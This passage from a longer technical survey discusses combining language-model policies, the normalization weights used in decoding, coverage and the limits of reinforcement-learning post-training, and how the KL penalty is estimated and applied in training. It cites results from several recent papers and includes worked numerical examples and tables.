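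It leaves out how much the policies overlap after the first token. The overlap is 1 after a 0 and 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after a 1. Multiplying the first-token probabilities by these overlaps gives 3/8 for both tokens, which restores the even split. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that, if the shared reference policy is counted as part of each reward, the divergence correction for text of limited length is −β times the log of the overlap.

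### Using the normalizers that the decoder computes

The decoder already calculates the missing information. At each token, it adds up the weighted products of the policies' probabilities and divides each product by the total, z. This total is 1 if the policies agree on the next-token probabilities and less than 1 otherwise. Multiplying the z's along a finished response gives a weight ρ. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that a response's probability under the exact product is proportional to its probability under the local decoder times ρ. In the example, responses that start with 0 have ρ = 1 and those that start with 1 have ρ = 0.6.

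A developer can therefore record ρ while generating and use it to choose among several drafts, without a reward model or another pass through the policies. The z's must come from each policy's normalized probabilities, because the normalizer of the summed logits is a different number. Cutting off unlikely tokens in the combined distribution also breaks the method, because it removes responses that the exact product would sometimes produce. If a developer masks a forbidden token in every policy, the method samples from the product of the masked policies, which differs from the original product conditioned on avoiding that token.

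Kurennoy and colleagues analyze independence Metropolis–Hastings, a selection rule that Gareev and colleagues applied to text in 2024. It generates M drafts with the local decoder and takes the first as its current choice. It then goes through the others in order, switching to each with probability ρ(new)/ρ(current), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. In the example, it always switches from a response starting with 1 to one starting with 0, and makes the opposite switch 60% of the time. The probability of starting with 1 falls from 0.625 with one draft to 0.531 with two and 0.508 with three, and every further draft cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

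The obvious alternative, importance resampling, picks one of the same M drafts at random, with probability proportional to ρ. With two drafts, it lowers the probability only to 0.566. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of drafts, the output of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the exact product as that of importance resampling. This holds for KL divergence in either direction, total variation distance and a broad family of other divergences. The proof matches the two rules' random choices so that, whenever they pick different drafts, Metropolis–Hastings picks the one with the larger ρ. With a limited number of drafts, responses with large ρ are still too rare even in the output of Metropolis–Hastings, so picking them more often is an improvement.

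The advantage is largest when the policies are similar. Halving the differences between them reduces the local decoder's divergence from the exact product by a factor of about 16. Importance resampling's divergence also falls by a factor of about 16, regardless of how many drafts it uses. With three drafts, the divergence under Metropolis–Hastings falls by a factor of about 4,000.

The theorem also applies to a single reward, where importance resampling is the same as the soft best-of-n sampling described earlier. A developer who already generates and scores n drafts can switch to this better rule without generating or scoring any more. Kurennoy and colleagues also found that the soft best-of-n paper reports the wrong rate for its two-response example. The divergence there shrinks in proportion to 1/n², not 1/n, though the paper's upper bound remains valid.

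### Long responses

Neither rule can return a response that is not among the drafts. Kurennoy and colleagues measure the effect of this limit by joining N independent copies of the two-token example. The divergence between the exact product and the local decoder is about 0.032 nats per copy, and the number of drafts needed grows roughly as the exponential of the total divergence. By their formula, a text of 1,000 tokens, or 500 copies, needs around 10 million drafts to bring the total variation distance down to about one half. This limit holds for every rule that picks one of M independent drafts, even if the rule has full access to both distributions.

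Yet each copy is easy to sample correctly. A sampler can run both policies one token ahead, compute their overlap after each possible first token, and multiply that token's weight by the overlap, so the total work grows linearly with N. The difficulty comes from postponing the correction until the response is finished, as in rejection sampling on whole responses. Sequential Monte Carlo can instead apply the same z's token by token. A learned estimate of the later overlap can also guide the decoder, so that the final selection has less to correct.

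The recorded weights give a lower bound on how much the correction has helped, but they can't show that the remaining error is small. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that no test based only on the drafts and their weights can reliably show this, because the drafts may be missing responses that have much of the exact product's probability.

### Does the correction improve real outputs?

Kurennoy and colleagues trained two versions of a small Gemma 4 model, one for accuracy and one for brevity, and tested the combination on 1,319 grade-school math problems. With 17 drafts, either selection rule moved the output at least 0.7 to 1.6 nats closer to the exact product, depending on the weights. Under Metropolis–Hastings, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and answers became 16 to 42 tokens shorter. Three drafts were enough for most of the accuracy gain. In a small test, generating three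 drafts together took 16% to 20% longer than generating one, though it used about three times as many tokens.

Importance resampling matched these accuracies to within 0.14 points, so the proved advantage made no visible difference on the task. A majority vote over the same 17 drafts beat both methods in accuracy by more than a point, although its answers were longer.

A second test combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness. The correction made responses more harmless but less helpful, and it lowered the weighted score at two of three weightings. This is consistent with the theory, because the exact product maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, so samples that follow it more closely can earn less reward. A developer who judges by reward alone may therefore see no reason to correct the decoder.

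Hamidieh and colleagues found stronger evidence against correcting. For three rewards that combined their simple text properties, they generated 64 responses to each of 16 prompts with the local decoder and used the recorded normalizers to estimate what the exact product would have generated. They compared both with the policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward. Distances are again relative to the reference's, and strength is the factor that scales the combined log-ratio.

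| Rewards combined | Strength | Gap between decoder and exact product (nats) | Distance, local decoder | Distance, exact product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The gap was substantial and grew with the number of rewards and the strength. But closing it changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations and moved the result further from the trained policy in all six settings, with a statistically significant difference in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that renormalizing at every token is not what limits their method on these rewards.

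Correcting for later disagreement can make the result worse when the policies are imperfectly trained. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case with two possible first tokens, A and B. Two perfectly trained policies would disagree after A, with an overlap of 0.6, and agree after B, so the best combined policy would choose A 37.5% of the time. The actual policies instead agree after A and disagree after B. The local decoder, which ignores later disagreement, chooses A half the time. The correction relies on the recorded disagreement, so it raises that share toward 62.5%. Each additional draft makes the result worse, although the recorded weights show no sign of a problem.

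The six settings also provide little evidence about conflicting constraints. Formality and sentence length build up gradually over a text, and a writer can usually trade one against the other at any point. None of the settings resembled the example of the warning and the apology, where one early choice makes it impossible to satisfy both constraints. The estimates for eight rewards are rough as well, because at the higher strength the 64 weighted responses were about as informative as 7 ordinary ones. The local decoder looks good enough for soft preferences about style. When hard constraints can exclude each other, a developer should measure how often outputs meet all of them together, since separate scores for each constraint can hide the failure.

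### Adding the predictions of diffusion models

Diffusion models have the same problem in another form. At each step, such a model takes a noisy image x and predicts the average of the clean images that could have produced it. A common way to combine several fine-tuned models is to add their predictions with weights αₖ that sum to one. Hamidieh and colleagues derive what the prediction for the product of the models should be:

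combined prediction = Σ αₖ · predictionₖ(x) + σ² · ∇ log Z(x).

Here σ is the noise level, and Z(x) is the overlap between the models' distributions over the clean image, given x. Like z for tokens, Z is 1 if the distributions coincide and smaller otherwise. The last term pushes x toward noisy images for which these distributions overlap more. This term is hard to compute, so in practice people leave it out.

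Omitting the term is harmless near the end of generation, when σ is close to zero and x nearly determines the clean image. The term also vanishes if the models' distributions are Gaussians with a shared covariance. Early on, many different images are still possible, and the models may assign high probability to incompatible ones. Adding their predictions then steers toward a compromise between those images instead of toward an image that is likely under both models.

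Hamidieh and colleagues tested the simple sum on 13 versions of Stable Diffusion, each trained on a different reward, by rebuilding each version from the other twelve. The results reproduced visible changes such as more saturated colors and finer texture. However, they fitted the weights separately at every step to the predictions of the model they were rebuilding, which could have absorbed some of the missing term. The test therefore shows that sums of predictions can express such changes, but not that someone with only a new reward could find the right sum.

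### Averaging the networks' weights

Developers can also average the parameters of several fine-tuned networks into a single model. This takes less compute than running every network at each token, but it lacks even the guarantee that the product has for whole responses. A network's log probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters, so the averaged network need not resemble the product of the originals. Distances between parameters are also a poor guide to behavior. Among their 20 models trained on text properties, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the changes to the parameters were nearly orthogonal, although the changes to the output probabilities overlapped heavily. They report that averaging works less well as the number of models grows, and it performed worse than multi-objective decoding in the tests by Shi and colleagues. An averaged network may freely produce responses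 that the product would make unlikely because one of its policies assigns them low probability, so a developer has to test the averaged network against every constraint as if it were newly trained.

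## Constraints that the reference policy rarely satisfies

Reweighting a policy, or multiplying several policies together, only rescales probabilities that those policies already assign. The result therefore depends on how often the reference policy satisfies the new constraint on its own.

### Zero, tiny and ordinary probability

The table shows what conditioning on a hard constraint requires at different rates of compliance under the reference policy. The last column gives the compliance rate under a soft constraint, with a reward of 1 for complying and β = 0.1.

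| Reference's compliance rate | Average drafts per compliant response | Divergence after conditioning (nats) | Compliance with the soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.6 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.2% |
| 0 | No number is enough | Infinite | 0% |

Compliance rates of 20% and 1% are ordinary, because a developer can keep drawing responses until one complies. A rate of one in a million is tiny, because filtering then takes about a million drafts per answer, and a soft constraint reaches 50% compliance only if the developer lowers β to 0.072. The border between ordinary and tiny depends on how many drafts the developer can generate per answer. A hundred may be practical for a report that a company generates overnight, but not for a live chat.

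If the reference policy never satisfies a constraint, the tilted formula multiplies zero by exp(r/β), which is zero for every β. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros usually come from the sampler. Many samplers drop the least likely tokens at each step, and a response that needs one of those tokens can't appear until the developer turns off this filtering.

Step-level guidance can greatly reduce the number of proposals needed to sample a rare compliant draft, because that number depends on the action-level coverage coefficient instead of the sequence-level one. If compliance requires 20 particular choices in a row, each with probability one half, only about one draft in a million complies, but a sampler that checks each choice needs about 40 proposals to produce one. The divergence from the reference policy is about 13.8 nats either way. A network trained to provide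 this guidance would see about one compliant example in a million ordinary drafts, so the developer needs a rule for checking prefixes or data from another source.

Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that a finite sample can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. If 64 drafts all fail, the true rate could be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million drafts, all of them failures.

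### Missing tendencies and missing capabilities

A chatbot may almost never answer in rhyme because nobody asks it to, and almost never state a company's new refund policy because its training data didn't include the policy. The chatbot lacks a tendency in the first case and a capability in the second. A developer can often tell which one is missing by changing the prompt.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, gave eight base models, which had no training after pretraining, a simple system prompt and a more forgiving format for calling tools. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the average success rate per attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6%, and the share of tasks solved within 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. The weights didn't change, so the models already had much of the necessary skill. On another benchmark, where they already did well, the additions made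 little difference.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the missing tendency token by token. The researchers took a 4-billion-parameter base model and a copy trained by reinforcement learning on a separate set of math problems, and tested both on 120 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt and the trained copy solved 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.2% alone.

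The base model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning but made a few poor choices. Its own probabilities were little help in finding better ones. Zhang and colleagues raised the probabilities of its responses to the fourth power, which favors the likely ones, and saw no consistent gain on AIME. A sampler with an answer checker would do better, since the base model solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

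### Covering answers and covering exact responses

A 200-token reply in which each token has probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The chatbot may still give the correct answer half the time, because very many other replies contain the same answer. For most constraints, the relevant probability is the total across all responses that comply. The probability of one exact response matters only if the constraint demands that response, such as a legal notice the chatbot must reproduce word for word.

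Counting correct final answers can also overstate coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes. The same precaution applies when a program checks a constraint, because gibberish can have the right word count.

### The Coverage Principle

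Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how well a trained model π̂ covers a distribution π of good responses. Their measure, the coverage profile, is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. It is the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times too rare.

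In the running example, if π is the reference conditioned on the constraint, the ratio is 5 for both C and D, so Cov_N falls to zero once N exceeds 5. If π is a demonstrator who always answers D, the ratio is 100. Both policies satisfy the same constraint, but the demonstrator's is 20 times as hard to reach.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. When rewards are pass-or-fail and the number of drafts is proportional to N, best-of-N's success rate is lower than π's by an amount of the same order as Cov_N.

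Their main theorem explains why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. Suppose a developer picks the model, from some class of models, that gives the highest probability to n training examples, and the class contains the distribution that generated them. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · min over ε of [ log M(ε)/n + ε ] + [ log M(c log N) + log(1/δ) ] / n.

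Here c is a constant, and M(ε) is the number of models needed so that every model in the class is within ε of one of them in the log probability of every response. Both terms shrink as the training data grows. The bound doesn't explicitly depend on response length, and it gets tighter for larger N.

The KL divergence between the data and the model gives a much weaker guarantee. Under that guarantee, keeping the shortfall below ε can take about exp(KL/ε) drafts, and the divergence usually grows with response length. In tests on a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence grew in proportion to length but coverage did not. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while the divergence kept improving.

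The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a rare constraint, because the coverage profile is an average over the training distribution. Suppose one in a million responses in that distribution shows a behavior, and the developer has 100,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that none of them shows the behavior, and the best-fitting model may then give it zero probability. This adds only one millionth to the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues note that if the data has a 10% chance of a correct response, the error on the task can be ten times the average error. By the same argument, the factor here is a million, so the bound is useless unless the average error is below one in a million.

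### The base-model barrier for policy gradients

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) derives how much policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO can improve a model that starts with poor coverage. In this setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, made of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. Only the network's last layer is trained.

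In the algorithm they analyze, a response with zero reward changes nothing, so learning has to wait for a success. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, the first success takes about 1/α attempts. The number of rewards needed to bring the error down to ε is, apart from logarithmic factors,

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the correct token can be separated from the others at each step. They call a prompt on-support if α is no worse than polynomially small in N. Training on such prompts is practical. A prompt is off-support if the base model does hardly better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability k⁻ᴺ. The cost is then exponential in the length of the response.

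They describe a whole set of prompts by its likelihood quantile, which at level ε is the value of α below which the worst fraction ε of prompts lies. Bringing the average error below ε requires a number of rewards roughly equal to one over this quantile. They prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm can do much better with the same base model and kind of reward. Better pretraining doesn't avoid this requirement, because the labeled examples needed to improve the quantile would already reduce the model's error to about ε.

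Rewarding each correct prefix lets the sampler find the correct sequence one token at a time. For N tokens and a vocabulary of size k, this takes at most about N × k checks instead of kᴺ. With 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, that is about 4,000 checks instead of 10¹⁹³.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic task with 32 clusters of similar prompts. For 4 of the clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training on about four million responses with rewards for the final result didn't raise that probability for any of the four, but training with prefix rewards raised their average.

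However, a checker that confirms every correct prefix is a strong requirement. If each prompt has only one correct response, anyone with such a checker can construct that response one token at a time and train on it as a demonstration. The exponential bound is also a worst case. A huge number of responses satisfy a constraint like politeness, and training on one prompt often helps with others.

### Planting and removing a behavior

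Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the starting probability directly. Their target was a movie quote about life and a box of chocolates. They made a "planted" version of each model by fine-tuning it on a mixture of quotes, 20% of them the target, and a "removed" version by training the model to give the target as little probability as possible. They then trained all versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding the exact quote. The table shows how often each version produced the quote in 10,000 samples before and after this training.

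| Model | Planted | Unmodified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

A starting success rate of 3.5% was enough for training to reach nearly complete success, after about 40 steps without progress. Training had much less effect when the starting rate was around 0.5%. Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", although their own table gives 10%. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with one for getting closer to the quote, letter by letter, raised that model's success rate to nearly 50%.

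They repeated the experiment on a single AIME problem with a 7-billion-parameter model, again planting and removing the correct answer. One reward depended only on the final answer. For the other, a language model judge gave partial credit for any of five steps in the solution.

| Training | Planted | Unmodified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
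| Partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough partial reward can teach a behavior with almost no support in the base model. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, but 3.9% is about one success in every 26 attempts, which is ordinary by the standard used here. When the starting rate was near zero, the model learned to earn more partial credit but never reached the answer. The five steps in the reward came from a known solution to the only problem tested, so the reward contained much of the information a demonstration would have.

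The starting rate doesn't fully determine the result of training. With all-or-nothing rewards, a starting rate of 3.5% was enough to learn the quote, while on the AIME problem the rate rose only from 3.9% to 10.2%.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at things it could already do. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In a 2025 study that Qu summarizes, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models often caught up when k was large.

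*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a model, always choosing its most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved each one within 64 attempts. But its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, so this example doesn't cover truly rare behavior.

Oh and colleagues extended the comparison to agents that use tools, testing 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks. The largest Gemma 4 model shows the pattern most clearly. On a shopping task with 128 attempts per problem, post-training raised the share of problems that the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

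In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base model gained more from retrying than the post-trained one. A model that usually succeeds early gains little from retries, so this doesn't mean that all 36 post-trained models could solve fewer problems. Small models benefited more from post-training. On the shopping task, the largest Gemma base model overtook its post-trained version after about 3 attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter base model was still behind after 128. Post-training may have expanded what the small model could do, or its base version may have needed more than 128 attempts to catch up.

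Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe offer stronger evidence of expansion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small network on single steps that replace a string of letters with one letter, or one letter with a string. The task was to reduce a long string to its original letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solutions to the harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

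It did this by merging steps. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" reduces to "a", and the trained model learned to write this as one step without being shown any merged steps. Training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts worked less well, because some of those attempts contained invalid steps that the model copied. Reinforcement learning also reduced the frequency of steps that were common in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter language model simplifying logic circuits.

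The training included easier problems, and 60% of them had solutions that fit within the limit. The model could earn rewards on those and apply the merged steps to harder ones. A frozen model can't do this, because reweighting treats each prompt separately, so success on one doesn't change the probabilities on the others.

### When the parts are there but the combination is not

Knowing the parts of a task is not enough for reinforcement learning to succeed if the policy cannot reach any successful combination of them. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) started with a model that had learned to write one-step programs and used reinforcement learning to search for two-step ones. In four configurations, the trained models solved at most 1% of the two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Partial credit for correct pieces changed what the models wrote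 but produced no detectable improvement. More supervised examples worked better, and a model given 2.5 times as many needed only 64 attempts to match what reinforcement learning achieved with 512.

Qu tested how many examples it takes. Three small models learned to rotate the digits of a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit, and they performed each operation almost perfectly. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Before reinforcement learning, some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. The table gives success rates per attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

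| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

According to the logs, the model in Gemma's first result had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough to start from, although the result looks like learning from nothing. A developer who plans to train should therefore measure coverage on the training prompts as well as the test prompts.

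Qu also taught the models only the rotation and then gave them 300 examples of mixed sequences. They still failed almost every time when asked to do the addition alone, but they sometimes used it correctly inside a sequence. Reinforcement learning then raised their success rate from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Testing skills one at a time can therefore miss a skill that the model has only in context.

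These results partly reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing behavior when the base model already succeeds fairly often, and it can build new combinations when easier prompts provide successes to build on. When every attempt earns the same reward, the rewards don't indicate which attempts to reinforce.

### Choosing between a new sampler and new data

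A developer can first sample a few hundred responses to prompts that the constraint covers, then sample again with an explicit instruction added or with the first steps of a good answer filled in.

| What the developer finds | What the constraint needs |
|---|---|
| The frozen model complies often enough for the budget | A filter |
| Whole responses rarely comply, but a rule can check partial ones | A step-by-step sampler |
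| The model complies when instructed or given an opening | A changed prompt, or training that makes the tendency permanent |
| The model can do each step but never combines them | Demonstrations of the combination, or easier training prompts where it sometimes succeeds |
| A step or a fact is missing | New data, or a prompt that supplies the fact |

A ban on cursing normally belongs in the first row, while the refund policy and the cloned maze robot that never reached its goal belong in the last. No sampler can fix the last two cases, because neither has a prefix or state promising enough to favor.

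Changing the prompt is easy but can still move the policy a long way. If an instruction raises compliance from one in a million to 50%, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is at least 6.2 nats, even if nothing else changes. The developer no longer needs about a million drafts to get one that complies, but has no guarantee that the instructed model is the compliant policy closest to the original. Its responses may also be shorter, blunter or less accurate, which the developer has to test for separately.

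## What fine-tuning adds to reweighting

Even when the frozen policy complies often enough for sampling to work, a developer may not want to generate extra drafts for every request. Fine-tuning moves that extra computation into training. The developer adjusts a copy of the model until it produces the tilted distribution directly, so each response needs only one draft.

How soon fine-tuning saves more compute than it uses depends on how often the reference model already complies. Suppose training uses as much compute as generating 400,000 responses. If the model complies 20% of the time, a filter discards an average of four drafts per answer, so after 100,000 answers filtering has wasted as much compute as training uses. If the model complies 99% of the time, that takes about 40 million answers.

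### Training toward the target

A policy-gradient algorithm draws responses from the model being trained, scores each by its reward minus the KL penalty, and raises the probability of those that score above average. By the shortfall identity, this minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the tilted distribution.

Distribution matching minimizes KL(π* ‖ π) instead. This would be ordinary supervised training if the developer had samples from π*. Otherwise, the developer can draw responses from the current model and weight each by π₀(y) · exp(r/β) / π(y), which gives more weight to responses the model produces too rarely. These weights vary widely, which makes training noisy. To reduce the noise, Korbak subtracted a baseline from the weights, a technique from reinforcement learning, and found that models then satisfied their constraints better and trained more stably on small batches.

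Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. It assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the tilted distribution, the difference in reward equals β times the difference in log-ratios, because Z cancels. DPO therefore puts the log-ratios in place of the rewards and trains the network to predict the recorded choices, with the loss

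−log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] ), where y₁ is the preferred response.

This loss measures errors in predicted preferences, not a divergence between policies. The policy π* minimizes it if the network is flexible enough and the data includes comparisons between enough responses. In the running example, suppose the data includes only comparisons between C and A, and people prefer C 73% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1. At β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when C is 2.8 times as likely as A. A policy that assigns A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.80, 0.14 and 0.01 achieves this minimum, but it complies only 15% of the time, less than the reference.

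Hard constraints also stop β from determining where training ends. The compliant response wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as the network widens the gap between the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, used pairs of this kind, always marking a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's. It reports that stopping early was important for good results.

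| Method | What it minimizes | If the network can't represent the target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | KL(π ‖ π*) | Avoids violations but may drop many good responses |
| Distribution matching | KL(π* ‖ π) | Covers the good responses but also produces violations |
| DPO | Errors in predicted preferences | Fits the compared pairs, with little control over other responses |

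Dymetman's three-token example showed both the lost variety and the violations.

### Estimating the KL term

Training rarely reaches even the best policy that the network can represent. One reason is that a program can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let ρ be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability. There are three common estimators:

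- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both k1 and k3 equal the KL divergence on average. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used k1, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced the GRPO algorithm, used k3.

In the earlier greeting example, the reference says "Good day" half the time and the new policy says it 90% of the time.

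| Sampled greeting | Probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good day | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Hello | 0.1 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A correct estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the policy samples. Subtracting the estimate from the reward treats it as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the change in sampling. If the program instead adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation includes only the change in the estimate.

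Putting k1 in the reward lowers the reward for "Good day" by 0.59 and raises it for "Hello" by 1.61, so training correctly pushes the policy back toward "Hello". Putting k3 in the reward lowers the reward for "Good day" by 0.14 and for "Hello" by 2.39, so training makes "Hello" even rarer and the penalty drives the policy away from the reference. In the loss, k1 has no effect on average and only adds noise, while k3 follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

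In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition math problems with β from 0.05 to 1. The middle column below gives the slope of the penalty in the greeting example. A positive slope pulls the policy back toward the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Pull toward the reference | Result in training |
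|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead improved scores for both models. In relative terms, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college science questions, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 16% higher on math and 4% higher on college science.

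Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default. The collapse of k3 in the reward strongly supports this, but the comparison between the two stable settings is less clear. They compared the settings at equal β, not equal divergence, and both scored higher at lower β. In the greeting example, the gradient from k3 in the loss is twice as strong as the correct one, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it acted as a larger penalty. The tests also measured accuracy, which doesn't show how close either policy came to the tilted distribution.

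The squared estimator, k2, has the reverse property. It averages 0.28 instead of 0.37 in the greeting example, but putting it in the loss gives the correct gradient, as *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) points out. It also avoids the exponential in k3, which can become very large when a program applies the formula to a whole response. If the reference's log probability is 20 nats higher than the policy's, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k3 unstable for this reason when training diffusion language models, while k2 worked.

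To save time, large training runs generate many responses with an older copy of the policy, so the samples no longer come from the policy in training and none of the four combinations has an exact gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older copy's, which corrects the gradient for each token. Another option is to compute the KL at each token by summing over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from samples, which takes more compute. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 does this when it trains a model to match its teachers, because sampled estimates can make training noisy and unstable.

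### What large training runs do with the penalty

Earlier open recipes kept the KL penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that lowering β increased the divergence and usually reduced average scores, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports β = 0.1 for its 32-billion-parameter model. Many recent recipes drop the penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that three popular variants of GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) omit it on the grounds that staying close to the reference may limit reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted it because its two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference.

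Other developers use the penalty selectively. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies its strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for math. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the penalty only in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model. When they removed it from that stage in a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, the reward crashed because small numerical differences between the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model on them had grown out of control. After the first stage, they collected short correct solutions from the trained model, fine-tuned the original base model on them, and continued training from there without a penalty.

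When a recipe has no reference penalty, other mechanisms keep training stable. The most common is clipping, which limits how much a training step can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the policy that generated it. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that, with suitable settings, limiting the KL estimator k3 is equivalent to limiting the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also excludes below-average responses that the current policy has become much less likely to produce. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the latest samples, and reports that GRPO without this penalty collapsed when rewards were rare.

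These mechanisms compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so they limit how fast it changes but not how far it moves in total. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that many rounds, each penalizing divergence from the previous result, have the same effect as one round with a much smaller β, as with the repeated conditioning described earlier. The policy therefore keeps moving toward whatever scores highest, and training on a single added constraint can make it lose behavior that the constraint doesn't cover.

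### When training erases old behavior

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study this loss in a simple model with two kinds of output, old and new. The developer wants a fraction α of outputs to remain old, and training sets the actual fraction, w. If the two kinds don't overlap, imitating only new examples has the loss

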